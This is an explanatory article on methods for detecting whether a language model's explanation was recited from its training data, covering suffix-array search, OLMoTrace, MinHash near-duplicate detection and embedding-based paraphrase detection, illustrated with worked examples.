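# Detecting whether a model's explanation appears in its training data

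## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that generates text after being trained on a vast amount of text written by people and, increasingly, by other models. If asked why ice floats, it will usually give a correct and readable answer. That answer is a constructed explanation if the model worked it out for the question at hand, and a recited explanation if the model reproduced an explanation from its training text, in the same or different words. Readers often cannot tell which it is from the answer alone. Researchers have tried to find out by searching the training text for the answer's wording, looking for near-copies and paraphrases, examining the probabilities a model assigns to a text, and posing problems that had no published solution when training ended. Most of their evidence comes from exam questions, code and mathematical proofs, and little comes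 from explanations as such.

### Why it matters whether an explanation is a repeat

People use explanations as evidence of competence. Nobody can watch a doctor treat every possible illness before deciding to trust them, and a record of past success may cover only routine cases. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *Why We Care About Understanding* that the concept of understanding serves to address this problem. Signs of understanding, such as a good explanation, let people quickly judge whether someone would be competent in an unfamiliar case, which is slow and difficult to check directly. An explanation is not reliable evidence of this competence when someone has learnt it by heart.

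Feynman (1963), in *The Problem of Teaching Physics in Latin America*, described such a failure. When he asked advanced students for Brewster's law, which gives the angle at which reflected light is completely polarised, they recited it immediately. He then pointed to the sunlight reflecting off the bay and asked what would happen if he looked at it through a sheet of polaroid and turned the sheet, but nobody knew. The reflection brightens and dims because reflection polarises light, which is the effect the law describes. Feynman also knew that the students had learnt the law from lecturers who dictated slowly enough for a class to copy every word. A language model's training data is the counterpart of those lectures.

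Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, gave a similar test to seven models from 2024 and early 2025. They asked each model to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to recognise, produce and edit examples of them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when the definition was right, they failed 40% of the producing tasks, 40% of the editing tasks and a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no recognition questions, where guessing would get half wrong. Much stronger models have since replaced these seven, so the figures are out of date, but the argument behind them is less dated. An exam works on people because they misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways, so someone who can define a haiku can almost always recognise one. A model's mistakes may not follow the same pattern.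 The experiment did not examine the models' training data, so it does not show that they recited their definitions, though recitation is an obvious possibility given how many web pages define a haiku.

Even an explanation that appears nowhere in the training data can be a poor guide to what a model can do. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models tune a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) and, in another task, the settings of a machine-learning run. In the compiler task, the models' changes tended to work while their explanations of why were wrong, a gap of 31 percentage points. In the machine-learning task, the explanations tended to be right and the changes unhelpful, a gap of 30 points in the opposite direction.

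Recitation also doesn't prove that understanding is missing, since a good physicist can quote Brewster's law word for word. But a listener learns very little from the quotation, because someone who had only memorised the sentence could recite it too.

### What a model trains on

Training data are all the text that developers use to set a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it generates. Developers supply this text in stages. Pre-training comes first and uses most of the text, such as web pages, books, papers and code. Post-training comes last and turns the model into an assistant, using sample dialogues, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts are scored. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines mid-training as any phase between these two and notes that the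 term has no standard definition. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), developers usually use it to improve a model's mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling of long documents.

Developers measure training data in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens used to train the 32-billion-parameter assistant in the OLMo 2 family. Pre-training used 4,575 billion, mid-training added 34 billion, and post-training added 1.6 billion. Post-training text is less than 0.05% of the total, but a search that leaves it out can miss the text that taught a model how to answer a certain kind of question.

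An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Take this sentence, labelled A:

"Ice floats because water molecules freeze into an open lattice that takes up more room."

It has fifteen words, so it contains eleven 5-grams, the first of which is "Ice floats because water molecules". Most methods of comparing a model's output with its training data rely on counting the n-grams the two share, because computers can do that quickly even across trillions of tokens.

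The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data. Developers usually give one date, but different sources can stop at different times. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report the dates for Olmo 3, a later model family from the laboratory that made OLMo 2. The web pages run to the end of December 2024, a collection of mathematical web pages to September 2024, a set of scientific preprints to April 2023 and Wikipedia to March 2023. An explanation added to Wikipedia in 2024 could not be in the Wikipedia data, but it might be in the web pages. Some of the text is more recent than all of these dates, because the developers had Qwen3, a model released in 2025, rewrite pages of mathematics for mid-training. The cutoff of the model as a whole is therefore later than the web date.

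Anyone can look up these details because Olmo 3 is an open-data model, meaning that its full training data are published and searchable. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, built Olmo 3 and the earlier family described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Ai2's newest open-data models, presented in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026, are five small ones of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 snapshots saved during training. Many other developers release a model's weights but not its training data, and the companies behind the strongest models release neither. The average transparency score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of the main developers, fell to 40 out of 100 from 58 the year before. The index found companies most opaque about their training data and computing power.

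### Three questions that sound like one

"Was this explanation in the training data?" can mean three things: whether the text occurs in the corpus (the collection that someone has searched), whether the model was trained on the text, or whether the model's output came from it. A yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the other two.

A sentence can occur in a corpus collected for a model without being part of the model's training data, as Olmo 3 illustrates. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering for spam, length, language and similar criteria left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Adding papers, code and other sources brought the pool to 9.31 trillion tokens in 9.97 billion documents. From this pool they drew the training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents, repeating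 the best web pages up to seven times and leaving out much of the other material. Ai2 publishes both the pool and the mix. Someone who finds sentence A in the pool must still look for it in the mix to learn whether Olmo 3 trained on it. Even a match in the mix is not conclusive, because the mix includes every document that contributed at least one token, and the model may have seen only a fragment of a given page.

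Whether a model trained on a text is also a separate question from whether it can produce that text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word when given the first 25 tokens. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. For every one of these surviving passages they looked up, they found near-copies that the deletion had missed. When they deleted anything that shared even a 5-gram with a passage, the new models could still complete about 1% of the passages, mostly patterns that a model can continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. Searching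 the cleaned data for an exact passage would have found nothing, though in many of these cases the model would still have been reciting.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and treat a match as proof that the model copied. One example in *OLMoTrace*, a search system that finds exact matches between a model's output and its training data, is a competition problem that an OLMo model solved correctly. One line of the solution calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which is 210, and the same line appears word for word in the post-training data. But any solver who set out the calculation in the usual notation would write that line, so the match doesn't show whether the model copied or calculated it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents their system finds as causes of the output.

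An explanation may also come from retrieval at answer time, in which an assistant looks up text, for example on the web, while composing its answer. Many assistants can do this. A retrieved explanation may be a pure copy even if it was never in the training data.

### How close is close enough

All three questions refer to "the text", but it isn't clear what counts as the same text. An explanation can match another word for word, with a few words changed, or only in content. It can also apply the same argument to something else, or merely draw on the same facts. Suppose A is in a model's training data and the model outputs one of the sentences in the first four rows below. For the last row, suppose instead that A is absent and the training data contain only the three sentences of D, each in a different document.

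| Degree of match | Example | What it has in common with A |
|---|---|---|
| Word for word | (A) "Ice floats because water molecules freeze into an open lattice that takes up more room." | Everything |
| Lightly edited | (A′) "Ice floats because water molecules freeze into an open lattice that occupies more space." | The content and the first eleven words |
| Paraphrased or translated | (B) "When water solidifies, its molecules spread into a roomier arrangement, so the solid is less dense and stays on top." | The content, but no two words in a row |
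| Same argument, different case | (C) "Solid silicon floats on molten silicon because its atoms lock into a framework with wide gaps, so the solid weighs less than an equal volume of the melt." | The form of the argument |
| Component facts only | (D) "In ice, each water molecule bonds to four others in an open lattice." / "A gram of ice fills about 1.09 cubic centimetres, a gram of liquid water about 1.00." / "A solid floats on a liquid if it is less dense than the liquid." | The facts, with nothing joining them |

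A verbatim match is a run of words in the output that occurs identically in the training data. A′ still shares a run of eleven words with A, which makes it a near-duplicate, a text that keeps much of the original wording but has small edits. Whether an n-gram count treats the two sentences as the same depends on n, because they share an 11-gram but no 12-gram. When checking training data for test questions, OpenAI looked for 50 characters in common for GPT-4, and Meta looked for 8 tokens for Llama 3. A′ would count as a copy of A under either rule. Edits disrupt exact matching more when they are spread through a text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables in code breaks a long exact match into short scraps that many documents share, after which an exact-match search no longer ranks the true source first.

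B is a semantic duplicate of A, meaning that it has the same content but shares little or no wording with A. A German translation of A would also be one. A and B share only the words "water", "molecules" and "into". B also mentions density, which A leaves the reader to infer, so someone might argue that the content is not quite the same. Semantic duplicates are not rare in training data, and developers now make them on purpose. Well over half of Olmo 3's mid-training text is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote or rewrote it. The mathematical pages that Qwen3 rewrote for mid-training came from a collection that also supplied pre-training text, so Olmo 3 may well have been trained on the same explanation in two wordings.

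C makes it harder to say what "appears in the training data" should mean. A model trained on A and then asked about silicon can reuse the whole structure of A's argument, but it must still correctly identify silicon as a case where the argument holds. For most substances it doesn't. Solid candle wax, for example, sinks in melted wax, and a model that had only swapped one noun for another would explain just as fluently why it floats. Part of C is therefore reused and part is new, and how much credit the new part deserves depends on whether another page in the training data already explained why solid silicon floats.

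If D were enough, the question would be pointless, because the facts behind any correct explanation of a familiar thing are almost certainly somewhere in several trillion tokens. By that standard, no model or physics student has ever constructed an explanation of why ice floats. D leaves out how the facts connect. The open lattice makes a gram of ice take up more space than a gram of water, so ice is less dense than water and therefore floats. A model that produced A or B from D alone would have had to make those connections itself, which is what people ordinarily mean by working out an explanation.

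## Word-for-word matches: searching an open corpus

The most direct way to check whether a model recited an explanation is to search its training data for the same words. A verbatim match is a sequence of consecutive tokens in the output that also appears in at least one training document. The match is maximal if adding the next token on either side produces a sequence that appears nowhere in the data. Capitalization, spelling and punctuation must also match, so "Ice floats" does not match "ice floats".

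A person could check one sentence against one web page by eye. But the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens, and a 458-token answer contains 105,111 runs of consecutive tokens that could appear in that corpus. Reading through the whole corpus for each run is impractical, so a fast search depends on preparing the corpus beforehand.

### Putting a corpus in alphabetical order

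A dictionary is quick to use because its entries are in alphabetical order. A suffix array gives a corpus the same advantage. Take a toy corpus of ten words and count each word as one token:

"ice floats on water and oil floats on water too"

A suffix is the text from a given word to the end of the corpus, so this corpus has ten suffixes. Here they are in alphabetical order:

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
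|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | and oil floats on water too |
| 2 | 2 | floats on water and oil floats on water too |
| 3 | 7 | floats on water too |
| 4 | 1 | ice floats on water and oil floats on water too |
| 5 | 6 | oil floats on water too |
| 6 | 3 | on water and oil floats on water too |
| 7 | 8 | on water too |
| 8 | 10 | too |
| 9 | 4 | water and oil floats on water too |
| 10 | 9 | water too |

The suffix array is the middle column: 5, 2, 7, 1, 6, 3, 8, 10, 4, 9. A computer stores only these numbers and the corpus, because it can look up each suffix from its number.

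Each occurrence of a phrase begins a suffix, and alphabetical order groups the suffixes that begin with the same phrase into one block. Binary search finds the top and bottom of that block by repeatedly halving the rows left to check. A search for "floats on water" starts in the middle at row 5, which begins with "oil". "Floats" comes before "oil", so the block must be higher up. Row 2 begins with the phrase but row 1 does not, so the block starts at row 2. Row 3 also begins with the phrase but row 4 does not, so the block ends at row 3. The phrase occurs twice, at words 2 and 7. Checking five of ten rows saves little, but doubling the size of the corpus adds only about one step to a binary search, so a trillion tokens need about 40 steps.

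*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to open corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens. Its search engine uses seven bytes of disk space per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the suffix array. One machine with 128 processors took about two days to build the array for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Counting how often a phrase occurs in RedPajama then takes about 20 milliseconds, whether the phrase has two tokens or a thousand, because nearly all of that time goes to fetching data from disk. The older approach was to store a table of every n-gram and its count. For RedPajama, a table of 5-grams alone would fill 28 terabytes, and it could not be used to find a copied sentence of fifteen words.

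### Searching for a whole answer

Infini-gram users have to choose a phrase to look up, but they don't know in advance which part of an explanation might match. OLMoTrace, which Ai2 built on infini-gram, therefore finds the longest match starting at each word of the answer, using only one lookup per word.

Suppose a model trained on the toy corpus writes "oil floats on vinegar". The sentence isn't in the corpus, but a binary search for it ends where it would belong, between row 4 ("ice floats on water and…") and row 5 ("oil floats on water too"). Row 4 shares no opening words with the sentence, and row 5 shares three, "oil floats on". No other row can share more, because it would then sort closer to the sentence than rows 4 and 5, which are its nearest neighbours. The longest match starting from "oil" is therefore three words long. The same procedure gives "floats on" from the second word,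 "on" from the third and nothing from "vinegar". The two shorter matches lie inside "oil floats on", so OLMoTrace drops them and keeps only the longest. A 458-token answer needs at most 458 of these lookups, which the system runs in parallel.

Finding the maximal matches is the first of five steps that Liu, Blanton and colleagues describe. A match also may not continue past a full stop or a line break, and it may not begin or end in the middle of a word.

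Most of these matches are of no interest, since a phrase like "one of the most" occurs everywhere. The second step keeps only the least probable ones. Each token has a unigram probability, which is its share of all the tokens in the training data, and OLMoTrace multiplies these together:

P(match) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n)

OLMoTrace ranks matches by the product of their tokens' frequencies in the training data, lowest first, which favors matches that are long or contain rare words. If five common tokens each make up one fiftieth of the training data, a run of all five has a probability of about 3 in a billion. If "open" is one token in 5,000 and "lattice" is one in a million, "open lattice" has a probability of 0.2 in a billion, so it ranks ahead of the longer run. OLMoTrace keeps one match for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. Liu, Blanton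 and colleagues first tried keeping the longest matches, but fewer of the documents this retrieved were on topic (49.4% of the top five, against 52.9% with the probability filter).

In the third step, OLMoTrace retrieves the documents that contain each match, or a random ten if there are more. The fourth step combines overlapping matches for display and lists each document only once. Combining matches can mislead a reader. If words 1 to 8 of a sentence match one web page and words 6 to 14 match another, the screen shows a single fourteen-word highlight, even though neither page contains the whole passage.

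The last step ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula. BM25 scores a document higher the more words it shares with a query, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for the document's length. The query here is the user's question plus the model's whole answer, so the top-ranked documents are those whose vocabulary is most like the conversation's.

At seven bytes per token, the index for OLMo 2 takes up about 32 terabytes. Ai2 divides it into twelve parts, and each token of an answer requires 960 disk reads (40 steps with two reads each, in each of the twelve parts). The disks can handle 80,000 reads a second, so an answer of 100 tokens takes about 1.2 seconds. Liu, Blanton and colleagues timed the first three stages on 98 internal Ai2 conversations, where the average answer had 458 tokens. These stages took 4.46 seconds on average.

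They also had the documents rated for relevance, from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). An expert's ratings of an early version averaged 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for the top five. For later versions they used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, after finding that its ratings mostly agreed with the expert's (a correlation of 0.73). The final version averaged 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five. Only 55.1% of the top five scored 2 or more, so nearly half of the documents a user sees first are on a broader or different topic. Even a score of 3 only means that a page is about the right subject. For an answer about why ice floats, a page on the density of ice could get a 3 without giving the explanation.

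Jiacheng Liu, who led the work on both systems, reports in the dissertation *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (2025) that, for the same 98 conversations, 96.7% of the retrieved documents came from pre-training, 0.9% from mid-training and 2.4% from post-training. Post-training supplies only about one in 1,900 of the documents in the index, so its documents turned up about 45 times as often as their share of the index would suggest. This is plausible because much of the post-training text consists of assistants' answers to questions, and the search starts from an assistant's answer.

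### The ice sentence and a competition problem

Suppose the only text about ice in a model's training data is sentence A: "Ice floats because water molecules freeze into an open lattice that takes up more room". The model then writes A′, which is the same except that it ends in "occupies more space". The longest match is the eleven-word run from "Ice" to "that". This run is very improbable because it contains "molecules" and "lattice", so it easily passes the filter, and OLMoTrace displays the page that contains A. A reader will see that A′ is A with a new ending.

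If the model writes B instead ("When water solidifies, its molecules spread into a roomier arrangement, so the solid is less dense and stays on top"), the search does not find A, because A and B share no run of words. In a real corpus B would still produce highlights, because a run like "so the solid is" probably occurs in some document. OLMoTrace would retrieve and rank only the documents that contain one of these matches, so it would not show A, however similar its subject.

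Liu, Blanton and colleagues published three case studies, none of which involves a model's explanation. In one, an OLMo model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the statement appears word for word on web pages that the user can open and check. In another, a story in the style of Tolkien includes the line "I'm going on an adventure", which also appears in hobbit fan fiction. The line is well known from the first *Hobbit* film, so the model could have learned it from many other sources.

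The case closest to an explanation is Problem 4 of the first 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). This is the competition problem mentioned earlier, and the line of the model's solution that also occurs in the post-training data is:

10! / (4! (10 − 4)!) = 210

Solving the problem helps to judge how much this match shows. A player picks four different numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery then draws four. The player wins a prize if at least two of their numbers are drawn, and the grand prize if all four are. The problem is to find the probability that a player who has won a prize has won the grand prize. Of the 210 possible draws, 90 contain exactly two of the player's numbers (6 ways to choose those two, times 15 ways to choose the other two from the six numbers the player didn't pick), 24 contain exactly three, and one contains all four. One of these 115 winning draws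 wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1/115. The competition answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator, 116.

The 210 cancels when the probability is calculated as 1/210 divided by 115/210, so the answer doesn't depend on it. The difficult part is seeing that only the winning draws matter and counting them correctly, and the matching line helps with neither. The line may show where the model learned to write (10 − 4)!, where many people would write 6! straight away. Liu, Blanton and colleagues display only this match and hide the other highlights in the solution, so their example doesn't show whether the count of 115 is also in the training data. Searching for that count, or for the opening words of the problem, would be a much better test of recitation.

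### Matches without copying

Stock phrases cause most of the false alarms. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) tested OLMoTrace by asking Olmo 3 Think for a short biography of himself. The model got basic facts wrong, including the names of a company he had founded and a current employer. OLMoTrace still found verbatim matches, among them "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which came from a page about somebody else. None of the documents he saw had anything to do with him. The false biography was made of phrases common in such biographies, so a count of matching words would have made it look copied.

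That run is eight words long, and the matches that OLMoTrace keeps are not much longer. Liu reports an average of 10.4 tokens. People also write runs like these without having seen the corpus. Liu, Min and colleagues took human-written documents that were not in a corpus of 360 billion tokens and measured, at each token, how much of the text just before it appeared in the corpus. The average was about eight tokens, so a highlight of ten tokens is weak evidence of copying.

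Some runs match because there is only one way to write them. The words "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occur 42 times in RedPajama, and the next word is "Approach" every time, because this is the title of a textbook. Standard formulas, definitions and legal names also match for this reason. For an explanation, it is more useful to check whether the matching words include the reasoning than to count them. The eleven words that A′ takes from A include "because" and most of the reason that follows it. Eleven matching words that only introduced the topic would be much weaker evidence that the explanation was copied.

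Neighbouring matches are also stronger evidence of copying if they lead to the same document. A match cannot run past a full stop, so a copied paragraph appears as several highlights, at least one per sentence. If one page contains all of them in the same order, the overlap is unlikely to be chance. The model may have written ordinary prose if every highlight leads to a different page, but a copied passage can also produce this pattern when it occurs on hundreds of pages. OLMoTrace picks ten of those pages at random for each match, and the ten for one sentence may not include any of the ten for the next.

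Ai2 is less careful in its publicity than in its research paper about what a match means. In a newsletter, Ai2 (2025) described OLMoTrace as tracing outputs "back to their source", whereas Liu, Blanton and colleagues tell users not to read the matching documents as causes of the output.

### Copies without a match

Errors in the opposite direction are harder to notice, because the screen shows nothing. Light editing is enough to cause them if the edits are spread out. Compare A with this version:

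"Ice floats because its molecules freeze into an airy lattice that takes up extra room."

Only three of A's fifteen words are different here, the same number as in A′. But the changes in A′ all come at the end, which leaves a run of eleven matching words, while the longest runs here have four ("molecules freeze into an" and "lattice that takes up"). Runs of four words are so common that a search could easily return hundreds of pages without showing A.

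Identical wording can also fail to match when it is divided or formatted differently. Infini-gram compares tokens rather than letters, so a search for "a" counts the word "a" and ignores the letter inside other words, according to *API Endpoint*, the documentation for its public search service. A search for a phrase cut off mid-word may therefore find nothing. Layout is a bigger problem for explanations. Some old web pages have a line break after every ten or twelve words, and each break ends a match with an answer that has none. A formula typed in plain characters doesn't match the same formula in LaTeX, the typesetting code that mathematicians use. As worded, Liu, Blanton and colleagues' rule about full stops seems to make a decimal point end a match too, so a copied sentence containing "1.09 cubic centimetres" would appear as two separate matches.

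The filter also hides other copies. A long answer may contain hundreds of maximal matches, but OLMoTrace displays only about one for every 20 tokens, so it may show a couple of rare surnames instead of a copied sentence in plain words. If a particular sentence seems copied, it is safer to look it up directly in infini-gram, which has no such filter. Infini-gram also accepts combinations, such as "Ice floats" and "open lattice" within 100 tokens of each other, and this search would find A even if someone had changed the words in between. A count of zero can again be misleading, because if one of the phrases occurs more than 50,000 times, the service checks only a random sample of 50,000 documents that contain it. The documentation warns that the count for a pair of common words can come out as zero for this reason.

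Finally, the text may be missing from the index. The attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning help set its weights, so they are part of its training data. The post-training sets that Ai2 indexed for this stage contain the problems and their correct answers, but not the model's attempts. The index would therefore not contain an explanation that the model first produced during this stage and has repeated ever since.

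### What is open to search at the end of 2026

This kind of search requires the full training data, which rules out all the leading commercial models. In June 2026 the public infini-gram service listed the complete training data of three Ai2 assistants: the 32-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, and the smaller OLMoE. It also listed several corpora that developers have used for pre-training, including RedPajama, the Pile, C4 and Dolma 1.7, but a match in one of these does not show that a given model trained on the text. The same is true of a match in the much larger collection of raw web text searched by infini-gram mini, a more compact successor.

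Olmo 3 was not on that list, but its users can run OLMoTrace on its answers in the Ai2 Playground, a website for trying out Ai2's models. Ai2 announced this when it released Olmo 3 in November 2025, and it added the improved Olmo 3.1 models to the Playground in December. Anyone building an index instead has to choose the right files. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page lists a pre-training mix of 5.5 trillion tokens for Olmo 3.1 Think, while the mix described earlier for Olmo 3 has 5.93 trillion. In the November announcement, Ai2 also named two other model families with public training data, Marin from Stanford and Apertus from Switzerland, but neither was on infini-gram's list.

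Ai2's Olmicro models, from November 2026, probably have the training data that takes the least storage and computing to search in full. The smallest model trained on about 620 billion tokens across its three stages. At seven bytes per token, an infini-gram index of all that text would take up about 4.4 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk. One big machine could build it in less than a day at the speed that Liu, Min and colleagues reported for RedPajama. But the Olmicro models have had no post-training, and the smallest, with 275 million parameters, is unlikely to produce many explanations worth tracing.

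## Near-duplicates and paraphrases

An exact search can miss a copy of a sentence with a few scattered edits, and it misses a paraphrase in different words altogether. A measure of shared wording can still find the edited copy, which is a near-duplicate. The paraphrase is a semantic duplicate, so finding it requires a method that compares meaning.

### Measuring shared wording

The standard measure of shared wording is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct n-grams that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct n-grams in the two texts together:

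J(X, Y) = n-grams in both X and Y / n-grams in X or Y or both

The similarity is 0 if the texts share no n-grams and 1 if they have the same set of n-grams. A has fifteen words and therefore thirteen 3-grams, from "Ice floats because" to "up more room". A′ has fourteen words and twelve 3-grams. The eleven-word run they share contains nine 3-grams, so the two sentences have 13 + 12 − 9 = 16 distinct 3-grams, and their similarity is 9/16, or 0.56. A and B share no 3-grams, so their similarity is 0.

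Developers use this measure to remove duplicate pages before training, and many set the cut-off at 0.8. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) used that figure with runs of five words, and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) used it with runs of five characters. A and A′ fall well short of 0.8, although a reader would call them the same explanation. The version with scattered edits ("Ice floats because its molecules freeze into an airy lattice that takes up extra room") shares 5 of 21 distinct 3-grams with A, a similarity of 0.24.

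Short near-duplicates get low similarity scores because one changed word can alter three 3-grams. Suppose A is in the middle of a 500-word web page, and someone reposts the page with A′ in its place. The two pages share 492 of 503 distinct 3-grams (if none occurs twice), so their similarity is 0.98 and a filter would remove one of them. But two 500-word pages that share only sentence A have 13 of 983 distinct 3-grams in common, a similarity of 0.01. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns of the same problem with short questions inside long documents.

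*On the resemblance and containment of documents* (Broder, 1997) defines a second measure, containment, that suits explanations better. It is the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in the other. A page that includes A has at least nine of the twelve 3-grams in A′, so the containment of A′ in that page is at least 0.75, however long the page is.

### Comparing billions of documents

After filtering, the developers of Olmo 3 had 38.8 billion documents to check for duplicates. These make about 750 billion billion pairs, too many to calculate a similarity for each one. Broder's paper also introduced MinHash, the shortcut that most developers now use in some form. It replaces each document with a short list of numbers.

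A hash function gives every 3-gram a number that looks random but is always the same for that 3-gram. For each document, the computer keeps only the lowest of these numbers. A and A′ have sixteen distinct 3-grams between them, and each is equally likely to have the lowest number. If one of the nine shared 3-grams has it, both sentences have the same minimum, but if one of the other seven has it, the minimums differ because only one sentence contains that 3-gram. The probability that the minimums agree is therefore 9/16, which is the Jaccard similarity.

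One hash function shows only whether the two minimums match, so developers repeat the procedure with many functions and count the matches. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web text, used 64 functions and 3-grams. With 64 functions, A and A′ would match on about 36 minimums, and the similarity estimate would have a standard error of √(0.56 × 0.44 / 64), or about 0.06.

Comparing lists of 64 numbers for every pair would still take far too long. The Somali project cut each list into 16 bands of four numbers and treated two documents as candidates only if they agreed on all four numbers in at least one band. A computer can find such documents by sorting them on each band, without going through the pairs. If two documents have similarity J, the chance that they become candidates is

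P = 1 − (1 − J⁴)¹⁶

This is over 99.9% at a similarity of 0.8, 82% for A and A′, and 5% for A and the version with scattered edits. The project then calculated the exact similarity of each candidate pair and removed documents only if it was 0.8 or above, so it would have kept both A and A′.

Near-copies are common in training data. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examined passages that occur 32 times word for word in the Pile, an open corpus. At least a tenth of them also had more than 32 copies with small differences. Counting only exact copies of an explanation could therefore badly underestimate how often a model was trained on it.

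### A search that tolerates changed words

MinHash is good at finding reposted pages, but a person tracing an explanation usually wants to look up one sentence. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) does this with a suffix array, as infini-gram does for exact search, but it also finds matches with words replaced, added or omitted.

It judges replacements using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words with similar uses have similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.

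A search for "open lattice" begins with words similar to "open" and drops any that the corpus doesn't contain. It then adds words similar to "lattice" to the remaining ones, looks up each combination, and drops those that never occur. Most combinations never occur, so the search stays manageable. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of test searches finished within 0.28 seconds.

If cᵢ is the cosine similarity between the i-th word of the query and the i-th word of the match, the score of the whole match is

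1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1−cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000

The worst-matching word largely determines the score. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" have one of 0.85, so "bronze medals" scores 0.62 as a match for "gold medal". An added or missing word also lowers the score, slightly for words like "the" and "of" and more for words that carry information.

Yoneda and colleagues tested the system by searching the 1.4 trillion tokens for 2,564 problems from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models. They flagged a problem if at least 80% of its ten-token runs had a match scoring 0.6 or more. Exact matching flagged 338 problems, and the softer search flagged 36 others. They checked those 36 by hand and found that 29 were real matches. Of these, 18 had only small differences, such as an added comma. The other 11 had the same template with different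 details, usually numbers. One problem was to find the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11, and the corpus had the same question with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by its solution.

A search like this could find A from the second half of the version with scattered edits, provided the word vectors place "airy" near "open" and "extra" near "more". But it compares texts word by word and in order, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and it has little chance of finding A from B, which reorganises the whole sentence.

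### Searching by meaning

A text embedding is a vector that represents a whole passage. The model that produces it is trained to give passages with similar content vectors with a high cosine similarity, even if the passages share no wording. To search a corpus, a computer embeds every passage once and then finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the explanation's.

An embedding of B will probably be close to one of A, but so will an embedding of the false claim that ice floats because it traps air bubbles, since that is also about why ice floats. It therefore helps to then have a language model compare the explanation with each of the closest passages and judge whether they have the same content.

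Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, proposed this two-step method after showing that paraphrases easily got past existing checks. They had a language model rewrite benchmark questions until an n-gram check no longer flagged them. In a problem about ducks, for instance, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day". They then trained models on the rewritten questions and tested them on the originals. Llama 2 13B's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

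They also compared detection methods on pairs of MMLU questions from three subjects, half of them rephrasings and half random pairs. They scored each method with F1, which combines the share of duplicates it finds with the share of its flagged pairs that are duplicates, and has a maximum of 1. Searching for shared 10-grams scored 0 on the rephrasings. An embedding search built on an English model scored between 0.81 and 0.99 on English rephrasings but no more than 0.18 on Chinese translations. Detection with a language-model judge as the second step scored between 0.94 and 0.99 in both languages.

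### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues applied the two-step method to Olmo 3 in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They embedded the post-training data of its Instruct version and a random 1% of its pre-training and mid-training text, which took eight high-end processors about two days. They then looked for duplicates of problems from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python programming tasks), CodeForces (competition programming problems), MuSR (murder mysteries to solve), and ZebraLogic (grid puzzles with clues such as who lives next to whom).

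For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, one study retrieved the 100 closest passages from each of five training sets. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each passage was a duplicate of the problem, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the passages it flagged. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The single closest passage was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so checking only that passage would have missed most of the problems with duplicates.

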